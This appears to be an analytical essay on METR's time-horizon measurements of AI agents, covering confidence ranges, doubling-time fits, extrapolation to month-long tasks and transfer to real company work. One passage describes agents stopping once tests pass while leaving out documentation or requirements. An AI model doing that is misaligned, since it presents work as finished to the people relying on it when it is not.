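*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The best models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. If an agent solves half of 14 tasks, the 95% range for its success rate on such tasks is roughly 24 to 76%. With a typical slope of 0.6, that alone makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of nearly four either way. A hundred tasks would reduce the factor to about 1.6. METR's ranges were usually about a factor of two either way, narrower than the 14 tasks alone would give, because the fitted curve also uses the results on shorter and longer tasks.

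Using tasks of other lengths to estimate a horizon depends on assuming a curve for the whole suite. In a comment on the post, a reader described estimating horizons only from tasks of similar length, without this assumption. The ranges became somewhat wider, but the overall trend was similar.

A few unusual tasks can also change the measured horizon a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its measured horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in such skills because they can be dangerous. If so, the failures show little about longer tasks in general.

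METR's larger suite narrowed the ranges at first. The upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times its measured horizon, and it fell to 2.3 times once the suite had more long tasks. Then the models improved further. The first four rows below use figures from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range | Upper end ÷ lower end |
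|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

The range for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it. A horizon far below 12 hours would conflict with the model's many successes on the suite's shorter tasks. But the model fails few tasks of any length, and some of the imitation suites contain hardly any of those failures. In those suites, the fitted curve falls to 50% only at lengths well beyond the longest tasks. The upper ends of the ranges shouldn't be taken literally, since Mythos Preview has a longer measured horizon than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper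 end. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, and says that the suite can hardly distinguish between models at this level.

A forecast that starts from Opus 4.6 alone is correspondingly vague. If horizons double every four months, they will grow from 12 hours to a person-month of 167 hours in about 15 months. Starting from 5.3 hours, this would take 20 months, and from 66 hours, about five. A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to any one of them. METR says comparisons between models are also a little more precise than the separate ranges suggest, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all the models in similar ways.

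High reliability is even harder to measure. To estimate 99% horizons, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken and impossible to complete, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### What the ranges leave out

Resampling covers only the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks and from chance differences between attempts. It treats the human times as exact, so adding a task with an estimated time narrows the range as much as adding one that people have completed. Most of the long tasks that helped to narrow the range for Opus 4.5 had estimated times. ErnestScribbler's wider intervals show that treating the times as exact understates the uncertainty.

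The ranges also assume that the success curve has the right shape. METR tried various reasonable changes to the statistical model, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models, while often raising the 80% horizons. This suggests that the ranges for the 50% horizons should be centred lower, as well as being wider.

The software that runs the agents also affects the measured horizon. When METR repeated its tests on the original tasks with a new system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78. Both models scored significantly higher on the old system, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. The ranges apply only to tasks like those in the suite. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen.

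In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues eased the shortage of long tasks and included a section of robustness checks, with appendices on estimating difficulty and on diagnostics for the horizons. But when most of the human times in a suite are estimates, resampling alone would understate the uncertainty, because it would miss any error the estimates share. METR could not remove that error by adding more such tasks.

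METR could include the experts' shared error in its ranges by multiplying all the estimated times by a common random factor each time it builds an imitation suite. If resampling alone gives a range of a factor of 2.3 either way, and the shared error could be as large as a factor of two, the combined range would be a factor of about three either way for a model whose horizon depends entirely on tasks with estimated times.

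## Extrapolating the trend

Forecasting when agents will complete month-long tasks requires a current horizon, a doubling time and a reason to expect the horizon to keep doubling at that rate. METR's published doubling time was about 7 months in March 2025 and 3.6 months in November 2026. From the same starting horizon, the first figure gives a wait about twice as long as the second.

### Fitting a doubling time

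The usual method takes the logarithm of each leading model's horizon and fits a straight line against release dates:

log₂(horizon) = a + b · (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b months. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this means METR found the exponential growth in the data rather than building it into its model.

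Five leading models are enough to show how the fit works:

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% horizon | Doublings above one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 minutes | 0 |
| o3 | 1.7 | 121 minutes | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 214 minutes | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 320 minutes | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 719 minutes | 3.6 |

The best-fitting line rises by 0.28 doublings a month, which gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Without Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be 4.0 months. A model at the end of the line affects the slope more than one in the middle, and the newest model usually also has the least certain horizon.

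The starting year matters even more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits the same kind of line to 80% horizons from February 2019 to November 2025 and gets a doubling time of 6.8 months, with a 95% range of 6.0 to 7.8. That range is narrow because the fit assumes one constant growth rate for the whole period. If growth sped up in 2024, the fit averages the rates before and after the change, so its doubling time is not the one a forecaster needs.

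### How much of the change came from new models

| Published | Models included | Doubling time | Longest horizon at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 5.3 hours |
| November 2026 | Recent models, on a longer task suite | About 3.6 months | About a working week |

The November figures come from Faisal's report on the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal names GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, among the models at that level.

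This looks like a steady acceleration, but the rows include different years and different tasks. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for both of its task suites, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortened the doubling time from 196 days to 165 on the old suite, and switching to the new suite shortened it further, to 131. So about half of the apparent acceleration from 196 days to 131 came from the change of suite. The new suite lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR had also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two lines are fitted to somewhat different sets of models. The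 long-run figure stayed at 196 days partly because METR kept the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Models released in early 2026 hardly changed the rate. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted the January suite's results for models since 2023, leaving out any with a horizon above 16 hours, and got a doubling time of 129 days. The further fall to 3.6 months, or about 110 days, must therefore come from later models, the added tasks, a different choice of years or some mixture of these. A doubling time of 110 days is also slower than the 89 days METR had already published for models since 2024. Like-for-like comparisons give good evidence that growth since 2024 has been about twice as fast as the long-run average, but not that it sped up again during 2026.

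### Errors of level and errors of slope

A person-month is 167 hours, which is log₂(167/40), or 2.06, doublings from 40 hours. Those doublings would take 7.4 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months and 14.4 months at a doubling time of 7 months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, agents would reach a person-month in spring 2027 at the faster rate or towards the end of that year at the slower one.

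An error of level multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If METR happened to recruit unusually fast or slow professionals, the factor could be as large as 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings:

| True current horizon | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 92 hours (2.3 times the measured one) | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 40 hours (as measured) | 7.4 | 14.4 |
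| 17 hours (measured one divided by 2.3) | 11.7 | 22.8 |

The forecast date moves by 4.3 months at the faster rate and 8.4 months at the slower one, whatever the target. But an error in the growth rate moves the date more for more distant targets. If horizons double every 4.3 months instead of every 3.6, agents reach 167 hours about a month and a half later and a person-year of 2,000 hours four months later.

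An error that multiplies every measured horizon by the same factor matters only if the forecast concerns real working hours. A forecast of the horizon METR will publish next year, on the same suite and with the same human times, can ignore the error because it affects both today's figure and next year's equally. An employer who wants to know when agents will be able to complete a month of somebody's actual work has to account for it, because that target is measured in real hours.

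### When the error grows with the length of the task

Suppose the true time of a task, in hours, is its estimated time raised to the power of 1.1. Estimates for one-hour tasks are then correct, but a task estimated at 100 hours really takes 158. Each time the estimated length doubles, the true length rises by a factor of 2^1.1, or 2.14, so horizons that seem to double every 3.6 months really double every 3.3 months.

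The error also changes the starting point. A measured horizon of 40 hours is really 58 hours, and agents reach a true person-month in 5.0 months instead of 7.4. Most of the difference comes from the higher starting point, since the faster doubling alone would save only about three weeks. With an exponent of 0.9, the true horizon is instead 28 hours, the doubling time is 4.0 months, and agents reach a true person-month in 10.4 months.

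Research on human estimators gives some reason to suspect an exponent above 1, but not enough to choose a value. ErnestScribbler found changes of under 10% in doubling times, which is about what an exponent of 0.9 or 1.1 would cause. If stronger people did the harder tasks, which has not been tested, the effect would also be like that of an exponent above 1.

### A bend where timed tasks give way to estimated ones

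METR timed people on most of the shorter tasks but on few of those above eight hours, so an error in the estimates would begin at roughly eight hours. An exponent instead spreads the error smoothly over all task lengths.

Suppose all times up to eight hours are right, but longer tasks really take 1.5 times their estimates. A 12-hour task then appears in the data as an eight-hour task. The measured horizon of the best models stays at eight hours while the true horizon rises from 8 hours to 12, which takes about two months at a 3.6-month doubling time. The measured horizon then grows at the old rate again. If the estimates above eight hours are instead 1.5 times too long, the measured horizon jumps from 8 hours to 12, as if there had been a breakthrough. If the error keeps growing above eight hours, with true time proportional to the estimate raised to the power of 1.1, the measured doubling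 time lengthens from 3.6 months to 4.0 and stays there.

METR's charts would not show such a sharp corner, since each horizon depends on a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. But the best models' horizons passed eight hours around the beginning of 2026, when forecasters were trying to tell whether growth had sped up. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in just under 19 months, which is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. If the tasks with estimated lengths are all rated 1.5 times too long, the horizon really doubled every 3.9 months.

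The 80% horizon offers a partial check, because METR has timed people on tasks of that length. Malo and colleagues give an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a model released in April 2026, whose 50% horizon was 17.4 hours. METR originally put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, so the 80% horizon doubled about every 3.7 months between the two releases, compared with 3.3 months for the 50% horizon. Fast growth therefore doesn't seem to be mainly an artefact of the tasks whose lengths were estimated. A better check would be to calculate the trend with and without those tasks, over a range of lengths that includes both timed and estimated tasks.

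### Using a formula beyond its data

Software estimators face a similar problem when a company that has built only small programs plans a large one. Suppose its records cover programs of 5,000 to 20,000 lines. Two formulas give the same effort estimate at 10,000 lines, but one raises program size to the power of 1.05 and the other to 1.20, Boehm's exponents for easy and tightly constrained projects. At either end of the company's records, their estimates differ by only 11%, which is far too small to detect given how much effort varies among projects of the same size. For a program of a million lines, they differ by a factor of two.

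That example assumes that a power law is the right kind of formula. Banker and Kemerer found that productivity rose with project size up to a point and then fell, so a curve fitted only to projects below that point would wrongly predict that productivity keeps rising for larger ones. The System Development Corporation's formula predicts negative effort for the simplest projects, but it could still summarize the projects it was fitted to reasonably well, because a good fit is little evidence about sizes outside the data.

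The horizon forecast extrapolates both to future dates and to tasks longer than METR could test. The January suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours. A person-month is two and a half doublings longer than that, and a person-year is six doublings longer. If the relation between human time and difficulty changes again at those lengths, horizon growth could speed up or stall even if agents' ability kept improving at the same rate. Timing people on even a few 100-hour tasks would reveal more about that relation than testing another year of models on short tasks.

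### Which curve to extend

METR compared three curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line and better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. METR rejected an S-shaped logistic curve because its early part looks like an exponential, so until growth slows, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

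How much the choice matters depends on the target. All four curves below start at 40 hours. The first two begin with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the last would have that doubling time if it were far below its ceiling:

| Curve | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.4 | 20 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 7.0 | 16 |
| Exponential, but the growth rate halves immediately | 14.8 | 41 |
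| Levels off at 200 hours | 15.6 | Never |

A modest acceleration changes the date when AI agents reach a month-long time horizon by less than two weeks, even though the projected horizon on the same curve becomes infinite after 36 months. A slowdown that begins now would change that date much more. Reasons for growth to slow soon therefore matter most in a forecast for 2027, but possible acceleration matters just as much in a forecast for 2029.

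The main reason to expect slower growth in time horizons is that computing power may grow more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. In its model, if horizons and computing power have both grown at constant rates, halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of horizons, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. The calculation excludes the possibility that AI systems improve their own software fast enough to make up for scarce computing power.

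Slower growth in computing power would have a smaller effect if algorithms improved independently of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in horizons and computing power for the rest. If algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, halving the growth of computing power would lengthen the doubling time only to 4.9 months. This depends on whether researchers could keep finding better algorithms without running ever larger experiments.

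*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, suggests that the fast growth since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) while it was still a small part of the cost of training. In RL, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If RL costs 1 and the rest of training costs 99, ten times as much RL raises the total from 100 to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. The post's best guess was therefore a return to 7-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown so far, though the post could still be right about 2027.

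The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI system able to do anything a person can do would have no finite horizon. If such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But we can't tell from this when growth would start to exceed the exponential trend, and the difference could be too small to matter over the next few doublings.

AI systems that speed up AI research would be a reason to expect the trend to accelerate soon. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.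 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Davidson considers the link from capability to labour much stronger than before. The link from labour to total effort is less certain, because a company with unlimited AI researchers still has to wait for experiments to run. A twofold speed-up without a visible shortage of computing power rules out the strongest versions of this bottleneck argument, but a shortage could still appear later.

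The horizon data don't clearly show the acceleration at Anthropic. METR's estimate compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons doubled every three to four months. Twice that pace would mean a doubling every two months or less. Horizons rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is one doubling every 4.2 months. However, the two models come from different companies, and Opus 4.6's horizon could have been as low as 5.3 hours, which would shorten the doubling time to 2.5 months. Long tasks may also be harder for agents than the old relation implies, in which case faster progress would not shorten the doubling time. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a good reason to give an accelerating curve substantial weight, though the horizon data alone would not be.

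### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues projected in March 2025 that AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years. Their seven-month doubling time, applied to a one-hour horizon in February 2025, gives about 6 hours for September 2026. The measured horizon was about 40 hours, which the projection would not have reached until 2028.

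The same paper said that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the faster doubling time at three to five months, based on only six data points. A four-month doubling time gives a projected time horizon of about 26 hours for September 2026. METR had good reason to lead with the longer record, but the six recent points predicted better.

Some forecasters were too optimistic about the pace. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of about 8 hours by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of 2.3 hours. A faster-than-exponential line associated with the *AI 2027* scenario put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. tdko doubted this after seeing GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The April 2026 model with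 the 17.4-hour 50% horizon had an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours, so the line was several months ahead of events within a year of its publication.

Cotra's forecast is the most useful one to score because it gave a date and a range. On 14 January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra set the median higher because growth might have sped up. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly the 80th percentile more than three months before the end of the year.

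By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. The January forecast gave that outcome only about a 1% chance, if it was lognormal, as its percentiles suggest. One model's result, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, was perhaps too little evidence for so large a change. At a 3.6-month doubling time, 40 hours in September becomes nearly 80 by the end of December, so the January median was too low and the March guess looks somewhat high. The final result also depends on how METR measures models released late in the year, and on whether its longer suite counts as the "sorts of software tasks" Cotra had in mind.

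A stricter test, which Malo and colleagues include in their method, fits the trend only to leading models released before February 2025 and compares it with later ones. METR's figures are enough for rough versions of this test. The rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of 5.7 months and predicts a horizon of just under 10 hours for September 2026. A line through the first four models in the table at the start of this section, which ends with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, predicts 9 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 32 hours for September 2026. The measured horizons were 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 40 hours for September 2026. So an exponential fitted to nine months of data did well over the following ten months, while one fitted to the two years before did badly. This is some evidence for using recent data in short forecasts, although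 a single success could easily be luck.

### Making a forecast that can be scored

A forecaster who says that agents will soon do month-long tasks can rarely be proved wrong. The following procedure makes it easier to judge afterwards whether a forecast was right.

1. Name the number to be predicted, for example the longest 50% horizon METR publishes for a public model released by 30 June 2027. The release date should decide which models count, because METR may publish a measurement much later. METR also skips some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the forecast should concern measured models only.
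2. Say what happens if the task suite changes. The January 2026 suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, equal to more than two months of growth at the recent rate. One solution is to score the forecast on the old suite if METR still reports it, and otherwise to adjust by the average change for models measured on both. If METR publishes neither, the forecast is void.
3. Choose the models, the starting year and the curves before looking at the result. Each choice should first predict some later models from earlier ones, and those that did badly should get less weight.
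4. Combine the uncertainties in doublings. For the June 2027 example, 40 hours in mid-September 2026 and a 3.6-month doubling time give 2.6 doublings, or about 250 hours. If the growth rate has a standard error of 25%, and the starting and final measurements are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, the total standard error is about 1.06 doublings. The 90% range then runs from 75 to 830 hours. A forecast in true working hours would need a wider range, to allow for errors of level.
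5. Publish the median and the range, with a date for scoring. The earlier scoring rule for 90% ranges, width plus 20 times the miss, works here with both measured in doublings.

Under that rule, the range from 75 to 830 hours scores 3.5 if METR measures 150 hours and 8.8 if it measures 1,000. A narrower range, from 150 to 400 hours, scores 1.4 in the first case and 27.9 in the second. Both forecasts should also be compared with a baseline that extends the latest published doubling time and uses the size of past errors as its range. If an elaborate model can't beat that baseline over several rounds, its extra assumptions are not improving the forecast.

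## From test tasks to real projects

A company that wants to know when agents could do a month of its own work has to apply METR's figures to tasks METR never tested. Software estimators face the same problem when they use a model built from other companies' projects.

### Using other companies' data

Barbara Kitchenham, Emilia Mendes and Guilherme Travassos (2007) reviewed studies that compared cross-company models with models built from a company's own records. Of the seven studies with independent results, three found no significant difference and four found the cross-company model significantly worse. The in-house model was more accurate in every study that had fewer than 20 in-house projects and tested the model by predicting each project from all the others. But that test builds the in-house model partly from projects that came after the one being predicted. The reviewers called the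 evidence inconclusive and thought that some companies would do badly with a cross-company model while others would benefit.

A company can check whether METR's figures suit its own work by having an agent repeat jobs that employees have already finished. If the agent succeeds on 10 of 20 jobs that each took employees about two hours, the 95% range for its success rate is roughly 30 to 70%. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, the agent's time horizon is then uncertain by a factor of 2.7 either way. That is too imprecise to choose between two recent models, but it would show whether METR's figure is ten times too high for the company.

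### Changing requirements and unclear goals

In the early 1990s, Albert Lederer and Jayesh Prasad asked more than a hundred managers of business software why estimates went wrong. The managers ranked users' frequent requests for changes first, and users' poor understanding of their own requirements near the top. Capers Jones estimated that requirements typically grow by about 2% a month. That compounds to 27% over a year, which is nearly enough to explain an average overrun, even without counting finished work that has to be redone.

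However, managers may prefer to blame their customers. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that the reasons people at a software company gave for estimation errors depended on their role and on how the researchers collected the answers. People tended to blame inaccurate estimates on things outside their own control. Changing requirements surely cause overruns, but surveys like Lederer and Prasad's probably exaggerate how much.

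METR's tasks have fixed instructions and scoring, so its horizons don't measure how well agents cope when the goal changes. They wouldn't necessarily cope badly. If a client inspects a four-week project every Friday and changes the plan, the agent never works more than a week without correction, so a horizon of about a week might be enough. But inspecting the work and explaining the changes also takes somebody's time. METR has pointed out that its suite contains no tasks with repeated human feedback. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an agent can replace a person who has a manager, or one who works alone, and we can't tell which from METR's data.

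### When the work adjusts to the estimate

The hours a team records for a job can depend on the estimate as well as on how much work the job needed. If a team estimates 100 hours and the job needs only 80, the team may spend the other 20 on improvements nobody asked for. If the job needs 120, the team may drop a feature. The records show 100 hours in both cases, so the estimate looks perfect. C. Northcote Parkinson described the first case in 1955 when he wrote that work expands to fill the time available. Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied an example of the second, in which teams fitted the work to a low estimate.

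*Peopleware* (1987), by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, reports a study of 103 projects by Ross Jeffery and Michael Lawrence. Average productivity was 6.6 on the study's scale when a supervisor alone set the estimate, 8.0 when the programmers set their own, and 12.0 on the 24 projects with no estimate. This fits Parkinson's remark, but companies may skip estimates for small or easy projects, so the lack of an estimate may not have caused the high productivity.

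A company that takes human times from its timesheets will have this problem too. A job recorded as a week may contain three days of necessary work, in which case an agent that completes it has a shorter horizon than the record suggests. If the team met its deadline by leaving something out, the record understates the agent's horizon, because the agent has to do the whole job as originally specified.

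Agents have no working day to fill, but their operators limit how much they may spend, and an agent that reaches the limit stops even if the work is unfinished. An agent can also finish too early if a set of tests decides when the work is done. It may deliver code that passes the tests but leave out the documentation, as a hurried team would.

### Messier tasks

Changing goals are one difference between ordinary work and METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes five others that METR itself listed in its original study. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few have a tight limit on a resource, few punish a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

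Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors" and scored each task of a minute or more by how many applied. Tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points. No model from before March 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

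Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, since the messier half is closer to real work. That would have lowered the horizons, but success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves, so the trend would have looked much the same. A larger problem is that real projects are messier than the tasks in the data. If each point of messiness lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points, a task with 12 points would have a success rate about 70 percentage points below that of an average task in the suite. For most task lengths that would be less than zero, so the relationship can't stay linear, but METR has no tasks messy enough to show where it changes.

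Unlike some test tasks, a company's own problems also have no published solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the original suite. Of these, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. A model may have seen some of this material in training, which would raise its time horizon on the suite without making it better at the company's work. It is unclear how much this matters, since models can fail at tasks they have seen and private tasks can resemble public ones.

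### When a person judges the whole result

In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its changes was ready for the maintainers to accept. The code often did the main job but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or didn't follow the project's conventions. METR estimated that someone would need 26 minutes on average to finish each change that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours an experienced developer needed for a whole task.

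METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026, using nearly 300 changes that newer agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed the changes without relying on the tests. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

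That inconsistency makes an 80% horizon hard to define. If reviewers accept only two thirds of good human work, an agent as good as those humans never reaches 80%, however short the task is. A fairer standard would be four fifths of the human acceptance rate, about 54% here. To apply it, people would have to do every task too, and reviewers would have to judge the work without knowing whether a person or an agent did it.

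Some work can't be tested automatically. Kinniment and colleagues included two such tasks, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, in METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap between these results and the models' rapid progress in programming. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that works, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

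Two tasks are too few to show how fast judgement is improving. If every attempt at a task fails, METR can't fit a success curve to it and can only conclude that the horizon for such work is probably shorter than that task. The failures are still a reason not to apply the software horizon to a whole research project, which usually includes some decisions of this kind. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised by the failures and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

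### Agents on OpenAI's and Google's own work

Model developers can also measure how agents do on their employees' real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use coding agents, what the agents cost compared with human labour, and how the number of experiments and of changed lines of code has grown. As with any line count, the number of changed lines is higher when code is long-winded.

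*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but on only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If both kinds of task took people equally long, that difference would correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon at METR's typical slope. A single horizon for "research" therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

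Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the company's October model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were being automated, but people remained involved. This is compatible with long horizons on separate tasks, because the parts that still need people can limit the speed of the whole process.

These internal results differ from METR's in the tasks, the measure of human time and the standard for success, which together determine a horizon. The tasks come from the company's own research. A company would more naturally measure human time by the hours of its own staff, who know the code, than by those of newcomers. A researcher at work also wants a result they can use, not just one that a scorer accepts.

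### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the internal data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons at 80% success and got results 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

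The ratio of 133 is the weakest of these, since it may compare one company's agents with another company's better model. It also relies on a high estimate of the 80% horizon, 26.7 hours. METR's update put the best 50% horizons at about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, so they should be about 7 to 10 hours, around a third of that estimate. If the internal horizons are the same in both of Naam's comparisons, the ratios of 33 and 41 rely on estimates of 6.6 and 6.2 hours, which are much closer to METR's results.

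Converting between the indices adds some uncertainty. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. If horizons doubled every four months over the same period, five points correspond to one doubling. A five-point error in the conversion would therefore halve or double the ratio, from 33 to about 17 or 66. Removing the gap completely would require an error of 25 points, more than a year and a half of progress, which seems very unlikely.

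The definition of human time could explain much more of the gap. On METR's own code, contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on each of four small problems. If OpenAI measures its tasks in the hours of staff who know the code, a 12-minute task might take a newcomer 76 to 105 minutes. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to about four- or fivefold. Four problems are a weak basis for this correction, but familiarity with the code is bound to matter most on tasks this short. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3, which would be too small to explain the original gap but could explain much of the rest.

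Using an 80% success threshold also widens the gap. Suppose an agent can't complete 15% of a company's tasks, whatever their length, for example because it lacks access to a system or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must succeed on 94% of the others. At a slope of 0.6, the tasks it can't complete divide its 80% horizon by 5 but its 50% horizon by only 1.5.

OpenAI's results look somewhat like this. If the 12-minute 80% horizon and the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks describe the same agents and the same mix of work, the curve through them has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is 11 times the 80% horizon, about twice the ratio in METR's data. METR's 40 hours is about 19 times longer than OpenAI's 50% horizon. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI's two results may come from different months, but a comparison at 50% would probably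 have produced a less dramatic headline.

Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. The example above shows why the objection about impossible tasks deserves the most attention. Anthropic's possible lead does little to undermine the ratios of 33 and 41 if, as Naam says, they match each company's horizon with the right model. It matters more for a forecast of the best agents at any company. Naam blames Anthropic for part of the uncertainty about whether it is far ahead, because METR had to redact the most important evidence from its assessment of the company.

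The gap still matters to an employer, even though definitions explain it. An agent that can't get into the right database has still failed, and the employer's staff do know their own code. Naam is right that nobody should take a 40-hour horizon to mean that an agent can be given a week of company work. But the comparison doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong about METR's tasks. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, and each doubling took four months, the horizon on the company's work would follow the chart about 20 months later.

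Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If that continued, the delay would keep growing and the forecast for real work would need its own doubling time. Four months is a very short period to judge from, since METR's trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. The tasks may also have changed, because researchers may give agents harder jobs once agents can do the routine ones. The success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Testing each new model on the same sample of old internal tasks would separate changes in ability from changes in the tasks.

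### When delegation saves time

METR's horizon doesn't count how long the agent takes, what it costs, or the time people spend giving instructions and checking the result. METR warns that a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate all tasks shorter than X. Working out how much time agents save would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work themselves.

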